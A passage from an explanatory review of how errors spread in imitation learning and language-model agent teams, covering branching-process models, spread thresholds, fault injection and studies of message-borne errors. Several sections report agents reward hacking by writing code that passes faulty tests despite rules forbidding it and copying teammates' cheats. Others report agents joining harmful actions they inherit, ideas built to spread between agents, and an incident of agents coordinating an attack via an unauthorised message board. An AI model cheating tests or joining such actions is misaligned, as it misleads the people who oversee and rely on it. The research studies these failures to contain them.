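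Newer studies show that the gain depends on the hardware and on the surrounding traffic. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that electric cars under adaptive cruise control held smoother speeds than combustion cars in similar situations. The paper attributes this to the faster response of electric motors and to regenerative braking. But it compared pairs of cars and did not measure how disturbances grow along a whole line of cars, and only 57 of its 326 pairs had a combustion car as the follower.

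Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted one standard model to recordings of human-driven and automated cars, then simulated traffic that mixed the two. Each follower multiplies a disturbance by its gain, so the total amplification from the first car to the last is the product of the followers' gains. In most conditions, automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify slow disturbances, and grouping the automated cars together increased the total amplification.

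Radio links between cars can bring the gain below 1. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison in which the same four cars amplified disturbances under ordinary adaptive cruise control but damped them when they could also exchange data. The links let a car respond sooner. In other tests, they made gaps of 0.6 seconds practical, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary systems. A car gets much of the benefit even if it receives data only from the car directly ahead.

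### Learning from an expert

A single agent can pass errors on to itself, because each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. Imitation learning theory covers this problem for programs that learn to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recorded demonstrations. Its theorems are about one agent acting over time. They would apply to a team only if one agent's mistakes put the next agent in situations that its training did not cover, and researchers would still need to prove that the theorems' other conditions hold.

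Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound for a learner that imitates an expert. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability p, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Over n steps, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most n²p. If a mistake costs 1 and any other step costs 0, this is a limit on the expected number of extra mistakes. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the limit is 10, while independent errors would add up to an expected 0.1.

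The square appears because the theorem does not assume that the learner can recover from a mistake. After its first mistake, the learner may be in a situation that the expert never met, and may then do everything wrong until the end. The chance that this has happened rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps taken, so adding it up over all n steps gives a total that grows with n².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which mistakes grow this fast. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, but in use it must rely on its own prediction of that previous item. With an error rate of 0.1 percent on correct input, the paper's formula gives an average of 0.05 mistakes in 10 predictions, 4.7 in 100, 284 in 1,000 and 4,750 in 10,000. The first tenfold increase in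 length multiplies the mistakes by 86 and the last by only 17. By then nearly half of all predictions are wrong and the error rate can rise no further, so the number of mistakes grows almost linearly.

Ross and colleagues also proved a linear bound under two further conditions. First, the error rate p must now hold in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Second, if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over, the total cost must rise by no more than u. The learner's extra cost is then at most u·n·p. If a mistake adds the equivalent of three steps to the total cost (u = 3), the limit in the example above falls from 10 to 0.3. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as n, and the bound is quadratic again.

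To meet the first condition, they proposed a training method called DAgger. In each round, the learner attempts the task, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation that arose, and the learner trains on these answers and all earlier ones. After enough rounds, the training data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u·n and a learner that can closely match the expert on the collected data. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

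*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic error growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert as it learns. DAgger's improvement therefore depends on the task allowing recovery from mistakes.

Errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). A learner can choose exactly the same chess move or word as an expert, but almost never exactly the same angle, so it is slightly wrong at nearly every step. The result depends on whether these small errors grow. The quadratic bound does not apply because it requires a low chance of choosing a different action from the expert, which a learner cannot achieve here. For discrete choices such as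 words, earlier theory limits the growth to a power of n, and in some settings a suitable training method removes the effect of length altogether.

Their first theorem holds even for systems that look safe because the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. The expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve no chance. The learner sees only recorded demonstrations and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. Its behaviour must also be smooth and depend only on the current state, apart from random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. For some tasks that meet these conditions, the learner's average error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^n times the error achievable on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. Here n is the number of steps, and 1.05^n is about 130 after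 100 steps. A second theorem shows that the growth affects a fixed share of runs, so the average is not explained by a few rare disasters.

The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that copies the expert closely enough to do well on the recorded data will destabilise at least one of the two. Errors shrink in each system when it runs on its own or under its own expert, but in a destabilised system they grow through the feedback loop between the system and the learner.

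Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable by itself, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth. They also find that plain copying works when the expert acts smoothly and keeps the system stable, and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations around the expert's usual path.

The first theorem assumes that each action depends only on the current state, so it also does not apply to learners that break this condition. Some robots do so by choosing several actions at once and carrying them all out before they look again. In simulations of one of the difficult systems, learners that chose four or eight actions at a time built up less error than those that chose one. Sending no commands at all caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and in the end they were smaller than those of every learned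 policy.

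## When does one agent's error spread to the whole group?

An error can do more damage without getting larger if it spreads to more agents, as happened with the invented contact list. Researchers use the mathematics of epidemics to describe how the number of agents with the error, or their share of the group, grows.

### The spread number

Suppose that one agent adopts a false claim and passes it to a few others, some of which pass it on in turn. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Whether it grows depends on the spread number, the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. (Epidemiologists call it the reproduction number.)

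With a spread number of 0.8, the first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect another 0.64, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … equals 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so the error reaches 5 agents on average, including the first. With a spread number of 1.5, each generation is on average 1.5 times as large as the one before, so the number of affected agents grows exponentially.

| Spread number | New agents affected in the 5th generation | In the 10th | Chance that the error dies out |
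|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 42% |
| 3 | 243 | 59,049 | 6% |

An error with a spread number of 1.5 still dies out 42 percent of the time, because the first few agents that hold it may not pass it on. An average over many runs hides this. In the tenth generation, about four runs in ten have no new cases, and the rest average nearly 100.

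The last column is calculated from q, the chance that an error starting with one agent eventually dies out. This happens only if the error dies out in every line of adoptions that the agent starts, so q must equal the average of q^k, where k is the number of agents that one agent affects. The correct value of q is the smallest solution to this equation, a standard rule that *EVOMAL* (2026) applies to coding agents that write their own library of skills. The table uses a Poisson distribution for k, which fits when many agents each have a small, independent chance of adopting the error. For a spread number of 1.5, the equation becomes q = e^(−1.5(1 − q)), and its smallest solution is 0.42.

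With other distributions, the same spread number can give a very different chance that an error dies out. If one agent in ten affects 15 others and the rest affect none, the spread number is still 1.5, but 94 percent of errors die out. If every agent affects either one or two others, with equal chance, the spread number is also 1.5, but no errors die out.

A branching process also assumes that the spread number stays the same from one generation to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with ideas they designed to spread between agents, such as a devotion to whales. Their rule of thumb is that if an agent passes an idea on in a share p of its meetings, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 20 percent, that means more than five others.

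In their teams of six coding agents, the ideas spread well when the first agent could message everyone. They spread much less when it could message only one other agent, because that agent often failed to convince the rest. In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept no memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. Some ideas survived ten handoffs, but others changed along the way. One message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept little more than the appeal to pass it on. Agents still spread such messages as readily as before, so a count of affected agents would show steady growth even though the original claim had disappeared.

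### Why the growth levels off

A finite group soon runs out of agents to affect. With a spread number of 1.5, an error in a team of ten can keep spreading at that rate for only four generations, counting the first agent as one, before the total number of affected agents would exceed ten. In a group of 1,000, it can do so for 15 generations.

Growth slows before that point because some messages go to agents that already hold the error. If agents meet at random, the average number of new agents each one affects is the spread number multiplied by the unaffected share of the group. With a spread number of 1.5, this average falls to 1 once a third of the group has adopted the error. In a large group where no agent adopts the error twice, the spread ends with about 58 percent affected.

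Agents that cannot adopt the error lower the ceiling further. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) measured this in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, using six copies of the language model Grok 4.3. Each copy had its own source for the answer, with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent. The researchers made one agent pass on a false answer with a stated reliability of 80 percent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

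| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the false answer | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The middle column shows the spread number for the first generation, averaged over 36 questions. The researchers followed 12 of these questions until the spread stopped. One neighbour in three adopted the false answer in every arrangement, so the spread number rose only because each agent had more neighbours. With five neighbours, the spread number was well above 1, but the false answer never got past the first generation. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the answer from whichever source had the higher stated reliability, so the false answer could spread only to the two agents whose own sources were below 80 percent, and it stopped once both had adopted it.

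The experiment shows how saturation works, but it can't measure how readily agents believe false claims in ordinary work, where nobody labels each message with its reliability. Niu and colleagues also point out that extra links raise the spread number only if each link carries as much influence as before. If an agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, the spread number stays the same however many readers it has.

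In their simulations of 32 agents, a spread number of 1.2 led to a large outbreak (defined as at least seven agents) in only 20 percent of runs. This was lower than the 31 percent suggested by the Poisson table because the simulated agents held the error for very different lengths of time. A few agents did much of the spreading, so more outbreaks died early. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a similar imbalance between language-model agents. The total number affected in that study grew roughly linearly because the spread number fell below 1 as unaffected agents ran out.

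### A model of who reads whom

Xie and colleagues account for recovery and for the connections between particular agents, both of which a simple branching process leaves out. Their model follows one false claim through a team and gives each agent i a probability s_i of holding it. Three quantities determine how these probabilities change.

The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it from one other agent in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round. The connection matrix A is a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each agent. A 1 means the agent in that row reads the output of the agent in that column.

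An agent that reads one holder of the claim avoids adopting it with probability 1 − β, and an agent that reads two holders avoids it with probability (1 − β)². The full rule is

s_i(next) = (1 − δ) × s_i + (1 − s_i) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s_j)]

where Π is the product over every agent j that agent i reads. The first term covers the case in which the agent already held the claim and did not drop it. The second covers the case in which it did not hold the claim but adopted it from at least one other agent. Suppose that an agent has a 10 percent chance of holding the claim and reads two agents that certainly hold it. If β is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, its chance in the next round is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64, or 67 percent.

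While the claim is still rare, an agent seldom receives it from two others at once, so the chances from different senders nearly add up. The number of holders then tends towards multiplying by the same factor every round:

1 − δ + βρ(A)

The claim spreads if this factor is above 1, that is, if βρ(A) is greater than δ. The condition comes from the study of epidemics. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015), for example, gives the same factor for the spread of a disease.

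ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the connection matrix, the rate at which messages would multiply per round if every agent forwarded everything it received to all its readers. In a mesh of five agents, each message becomes four in the next round, so ρ is 4. In a star with four workers, the orchestrator turns one message into four, but each worker sends only one back. The number of messages quadruples every two rounds, equivalent to doubling every round, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, every message eventually reaches the last agent and stops, so ρ is 0. ρ is also 0 in any other team where no message can return to an agent that has already sent it. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, found that the spectral radius falls as more of a network's links become one-way, which makes an epidemic harder to start.

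If every agent has k readers, ρ equals k, and the condition βρ > δ is equivalent to a spread number above 1. An agent holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and passes it to about βk others each round, so its spread number is βk/δ, which is above 1 when βk > δ.

### Testing the condition

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from teams of five agents that worked together for five rounds:

| Arrangement | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Final share of agents affected |
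|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The star and the mesh meet the condition and the claim did spread, but this is a weak test because recovery rates are so close to zero that almost any team with a loop would meet the condition. The formula gives the mesh a spread number of 59, which in a team of five just means that everyone will soon hold the claim. At the estimated rates, the number of holders would initially multiply by about 2.4 every round, so one holder would become five in less than two rounds, leaving hardly any exponential growth to observe.

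The chain fails the condition, since βρ is 0 and δ is above 0, yet 92 percent of its agents ended up affected. This is possible because the condition describes the long run. In a one-way chain, the claim stops at the last agent, then slowly disappears as agents drop it. But with a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent would hold it for 200 rounds on average, and these runs lasted only five. The claim advanced one agent at a time, so the number of holders grew linearly. A spectral radius of 0 rules out sustained exponential growth, but an error can still pass through the team once.

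Most teams work for a limited number of rounds, so their long-run behavior matters less. Yu and colleagues therefore treat each call to an agent as a separate point in time. The run then contains no loops, even if the same two agents reply to each other repeatedly, because each message can affect only later ones. They add up an early error's effects on the final output along every path between the two. This sum is always finite, so the method needs no condition like the one on ρ. It predicts how much the output's content will change rather than the share of agents affected.

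Xie and colleagues also tested a chain in which each of the four links had a 30 percent chance of running both ways. Even one two-way link raises ρ to at least 1, which would easily meet the condition. The final share was 82 percent, lower than in the plain chain.

A claim can also stay contained in a team that meets the condition. When the researchers switched on their message filter in a star and a mesh, their estimates of βρ stayed above δ, but the claim reached only 4 to 18 percent of agents. The implied growth was 7 to 15 percent a round, too slow for the claim to reach many agents in a short run. The researchers describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

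We can learn little from their estimates about how agents treat plausible mistakes. The paper says that A can be worked out from records of which messages each agent received, but the researchers set it by hand for the table above. They used a random codeword as the claim and counted an agent as affected if its output contained an exact copy, so the transmission rates are rates of copying a meaningless string. They ran each arrangement only 20 times, and the fitted model gave every agent the same starting probability, so it did not follow a single claim outward from the agent that first held it.

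The researchers later fitted the model to records of false claims with real content spreading through six software frameworks. The model fit these records much less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points in the share of agents affected, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codeword.

### Planted errors in working teams

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues put the outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions, in teams of three or four agents. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 percent had. Some teams included a reviewer or tester, but this did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

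In star-shaped teams, the notice's spread depended heavily on where it started. When the researchers gave it to the orchestrator, it reached everyone. When they gave it to a worker, the final rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. One worker makes up 25 percent of a team of four, so if these figures are average shares of agents, then in many runs even the worker that received the notice did not adopt it.

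The condition βρ > δ cannot explain this difference, because it is the same wherever the error starts. The theory behind it predicts that an error spreads faster from the centre of a star, but only by a factor of about 1.7 in a team with three workers. The measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. A likely reason for the gap is that the model assumes all agents are equally likely to believe one another, while an orchestrator gives orders to its workers and can ignore what they report.

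An agent also has good reason to trust its own standing instructions. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether the team's final output contained it. When the message stated the claim plainly, the output seldom did. In LangChain, the claim appeared in the output in 0 to 3 percent of runs, depending on the type of task. The main exception was MetaGPT, where it appeared in 47 percent of runs on multi-step mathematics problems. False authority made the claims much more likely to reach the output in every framework.

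Adoption by every agent in one test is therefore compatible with near-total failure in the other, because the first measures the share of agents that take up an instruction and the second measures how often a colleague's false statement survives to the end. Estimating a transmission rate for a real team requires knowing whether its likely errors are more like those instructions or those false statements.

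The researchers also counted how many rounds of output had already absorbed the error when someone corrected it. The average rose roughly linearly, from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction, which they call consensus inertia. But the figures measure how much work the error has affected, which would rise even if agents accepted every correction at once.

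### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Agents can also pick up a way of working from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could submit honest code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. The instructions forbade cheating. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone.

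Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the previous round's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

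The first accepted cheat accounted for most of the rise in cheating, and further examples added less than Xie and colleagues' model would predict. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a related language model, the share of agents that cheated rose from 17 percent with no accepted cheats in the record to 58 percent with one and 68 percent with three. Xie and colleagues' model assumes that each example gives an agent a separate and equal chance of adopting the cheat, which would put the share at about 89 percent with three examples. Some agents probably won't cheat on certain problems however many examples they see, so the spread levels off at a lower share.

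Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating would spread further. Each agent worked on the same problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether that code had passed. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code, leaving 191 free to choose whether to cheat. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

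When the planted honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Thirty percent is about 57 agents in each network, so cheating continued well beyond the planted cheater's six neighbours. But most of the roughly 21 agents that cheated in that first round must have started on their own, because only the six neighbours could have seen the planted cheat. A further experiment suggests that seeing teammates fail may have led them to cheat, since 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test and none did when the record was empty.

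The rise from 11 to 30 percent fits exponential growth of about 40 percent a round and a steady gain of about six percentage points a round equally well. Four rounds are too few to tell the two apart. The cheating stopped when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In smaller tests, cheating did carry over within a single conversation. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70 percent of the time on the next, compared with 32 percent for an agent that had seen an empty record. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time.

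Vaid also tested ways to slow the spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated even after a warning. In the large networks, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them.

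These rates may be higher than those for ordinary mistakes. The agents had no honest way to pass the test, so a teammate's cheat solved a problem for them, whereas a wrong figure in a report doesn't help the next agent in this way. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

That result does not extend to every model from the same company. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents examples written by a model that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheating in up to 85 percent of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent.

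Hu and colleagues then arranged agents in a chain, with each one learning from code by the agent before it that had passed the tests. They derive a condition for the share of cheating code to grow from one agent to the next. While that share is small, it multiplies at each step by

k × θ / u

where k is the number of examples that each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its rate of success when none of them are. Honest successes appear in the formula because they dilute the examples that the next agent receives. With five examples and a θ of 8 percent, the factor is 0.8 if agents succeed honestly half the time, and the cheating dies out. On harder problems, where they succeed only 20 percent of the time, the factor is 2.

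The experiments fit this pattern. Over the full range of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those chains, the copied code also came with more frequent and more persuasive justifications. The same model can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how hard its work is.

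An agent that rarely starts something harmful may still often join in. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested four models in 20 scenarios. The models took harmful actions in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 percent of tasks that they took over from an agent already doing something harmful. The researchers measured only a single handover and did not show that the behaviour would keep spreading by itself.

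Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents spread an error to one another or already shared a tendency to make it. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, with roughly 1,200 participants by one independent count. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it is not yet clear how strongly the agents influenced one another. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so many may have been inclined to misbehave before they read it.

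## Do language-model agents correct the errors they receive?

Whether an error fades or grows as it passes between agents depends largely on how often they correct it. Some researchers study mistakes that agents make on their own. Others plant an error and compare the result with a run without it. Engineers call this fault injection, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that the method suits faults too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a working system.

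The results range from steady improvement to complete failure. Agents seem to correct the most errors when their job is to revise a text or when a mistake triggers a visible warning, and the fewest when the error is in their own instructions.

### Chains that revise an answer

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote a new version. To score an answer for unsupported content, the researchers split it into individual claims, compared each claim with a list of reference facts, and had a language model judge it as well.

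The average score, where lower is better, fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. The researchers also matched each claim with the closest claim in the next answer. Of the claims they tracked, the next agent corrected 35.2 percent, weakened 19.4 percent, kept 21.3 percent unchanged and deleted 11.4 percent. It made 7.3 percent worse and spoiled or removed another 3.8 percent that had been right. Deleting an unsupported claim lowers the score just as correcting it does, but the reader learns less. The deletions and spoiled claims help explain why factual accuracy slipped while the main score improved.

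The fall in the score is hard to interpret because each model seems to have held the same position in every chain. GPT-5.3's overall average score is 0.417564, exactly the average of the first agents' scores in the two kinds of chain. Llama-3-70B's average is 0.272413, identical to the third agents' score. DeepSeek-V3 must therefore have come second every time. If Llama-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would have fallen even if each agent had ignored everything it received.

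The sizes of the drops in score also suggest that the models differ. If every agent had the same gain below 1 and added the same amount of new error, each drop would be smaller than the one before. The published averages imply a score of about 0.352 for the middle agent in chains of three, so the score fell by 0.071 at the first handoff and by slightly more, 0.079, at the second.

In a further test, Jamshidi and colleagues put the three models in every possible order:

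| Model in last place | Final score for unsupported content | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

The choice of last model clearly matters, but some of the improvement remains after accounting for it. A single agent scored about 0.418, with a factual accuracy of 0.792. Both figures match GPT-5.3's results as the first agent in a chain, so the single agent was almost certainly GPT-5.3. When that model came last in a chain of three, its score was about a fifth lower than when it worked alone, and its factual accuracy was almost the same. A fifth is a fairer estimate of the earlier agents' contribution than the 36 percent fall in the main runs. The paper gives no solo scores for the other two models, so we can't make the same comparison for them.

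Some of that improvement may not require other agents. When a single model revised its own answer, the score was 0.371, roughly halfway from 0.418 to the scores of the chains that ended with GPT-5.3. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.333 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.352 in another. Those scores are close to the chains' scores, and the agent's factual accuracy was higher, at 0.798 or 0.815.

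Jamshidi and colleagues also planned chains of five and seven agents, and chains with planted errors, but report no results for either. Two handoffs are too few to show whether the score would keep falling, level off or rise again.

### How much of an error each agent passes on

Planting an error avoids the problem of changing models, because everything else about the two runs can stay the same. Yu and colleagues used matched runs and had a language model score the changes in each agent's input and output from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. From many such pairs, they estimated how strongly each agent responds to a change in what it reads.

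The research team of searcher, analyst and writer shows how these responses combine. Suppose a planted error changes the searcher's input by 0.5 on one of the scales. If the searcher passes on 80 percent of any change, its output changes by 0.4. If the analyst passes on 50 percent, its output changes by 0.2, and if the writer passes on 90 percent, the final answer changes by 0.18. If the writer instead draws half of its input from the searcher and half from the analyst, its input changes by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the final answer by 0.27. More of the error gets through because the extra link bypasses the analyst, which removes the largest share of it.

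Yu and colleagues use a table of numbers in place of each percentage, because an error of one kind can turn into another. A factual error in the input, for example, may lead to invented content in the output. For each call to an agent, the model is

change in input = A × (changes in everything the agent reads)

change in output = M × (change in input)

where A and M are the two tables. The researchers estimated them on one set of questions and then predicted the change in the final answer on new questions. For each prediction, they measured only the change at the point where the error entered, and calculated the rest from agent to agent.

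They then ranked the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the final answer, and compared the predicted order with the measured one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three language models they tested. The best of the simpler rules, which predicted the effect on the final answer directly from the planted error without following the agents in between, reached only 0.36 to 0.58.

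The comparison is a little unfair to the simpler rules because they had to apply one formula wherever the error entered, while the full method used different numbers depending on whether one agent or all of them had received it. That information alone would improve the ranking, because errors in a shared input do much more damage. The full method was far better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. On the scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the best simpler rule. Its rank correlation varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subjects. The scoring was not fully blind, because the language model that scored the differences also received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

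These responses resemble gains, but they measure how much the output changes rather than how wrong it becomes. An agent that replaces one false date with another changes its output without making it worse. The run without the planted error may also contain mistakes.

Final accuracy depended heavily on how the team was arranged. In a mesh of agents running on Qwen2.5-14B, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38 to 8 percent. A team that worked through rounds of feedback fell only from 34 to 28 percent. When just one agent received the error, accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 4 points. This does not prove that agents corrected the error, because other agents with a clean copy of the input can outvote it. An error also can't lower accuracy on questions the team would have got wrong anyway, and both the mesh and the feedback team got most questions wrong without any planted error.

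Applying the same reasoning in reverse can show where a fault began. Yu and colleagues disabled an agent at the start of a workflow, then looked for the agent whose output had worsened by more than its inputs could explain. This method found the disabled agent 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for picking the agent whose output had changed most. An agent far from the source can produce the most visibly damaged output even when it is working correctly.

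### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested whether an agent that could find the right answer by itself would reject a wrong one. One agent, usually GPT-4o mini, answered a question and passed its answer and reasoning to a second agent, which also had the documents or database description needed to work out the answer. The researchers compared the second agent's answers with and without the message, using five sets of questions and five models as the second agent.

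Without a message, the receivers reliably solved 2,667 questions. With the sender's message, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11 percent, and 32 percent in the worst combination of model and question set. In 77 of the 82 such reversals that the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer. The 11 percent understates how often a wrong message misleads the receiver, because the 2,667 questions include those the sender answered correctly.

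Gong and colleagues tested whether the message itself was responsible by editing its conclusion and leaving most of the rest unchanged. Changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered the receivers' accuracy in all 11 combinations they tested, and correcting a wrong conclusion raised it in all 11. For receivers that had their own evidence, the harm from wrong messages and the benefit from right ones nearly cancelled. Messages lowered these receivers' overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

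Several obvious remedies failed. Receivers made about as many reversals when the researchers labelled the message as unverified tool output, and they still gave way to the message when they had answered the question before seeing it. Instructing them to put the evidence first did not help. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models on some questions and hurt others. The two stronger models whose written reasoning the researchers examined typically cited the right evidence but then gave the sender's wrong answer. Telling the receiver exactly where the sender's error was helped most, but this requires someone to find the error first.

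A message with a wrong conclusion can still contain useful work. On one set of questions, the sender was Kimi K2.6, a stronger model that wrote much longer explanations. When its answer was wrong, its messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the rest. The correct answer often appeared in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver picked it out. Counting every message with a wrong answer as a transmitted error would miss these gains.

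### Errors in instructions

Agents have much more trouble with errors that come with authority. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in three multi-agent systems, first running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. They took the tasks that each system could solve normally and measured the share that it still solved with the fault. One of the systems was MetaGPT, which passes a programming job along a chain of agents:

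| Planted fault | Solved tasks that MetaGPT still solved |
|---|---|
| An order to trust other agents without checking | 0% |
| Contradictory or vague task instructions | 14% or less |
| Two conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% |
| False statements in an agent's output | 45% with GPT-5, 23% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| A plan that cannot work | 56% with GPT-5, 44% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Badly formatted requests to a tool | More than 90% |
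| Repeated, circular or misdirected messages | More than 93% |

The faults in the top three rows are all in instructions, and they did the most damage. But in some of these tests, the agents had no way to correct the fault. In one example of a vague instruction from Jia and colleagues, "Organize the data appropriately" replaces "Sort by revenue descending". No agent could work out from the new wording which order the user wanted. A failure on such a task shows that the team lost information, not that its agents accept errors too readily.

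Ordering an agent to trust what it receives is a cleaner test, because the agent can still find the correct answer. Jia and colleagues tried this on Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, in which a judge agent checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for correction. They told the judge to trust the answers unconditionally, then planted errors in the reasoning behind them. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6 percent of the tasks it had solved before. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it solved 71 percent, because the judge often ignored the order and objected. Jia and colleagues attribute GPT-5's failure to its greater obedience.

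When nobody interfered with the judge, checking seemed to help a lot. After the researchers planted an unworkable plan, Table-Critic still solved more than 89 percent of the tasks it had solved without one, compared with 44 to 56 percent for MetaGPT. But the two systems did different work, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once. This matters most for the third system, Camel, which solved only 33 to 38 percent of its online shopping tasks without any fault. It may have solved some of those by luck, so its later failures may not all be due to the planted fault.

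### Noticing an error and being free to object

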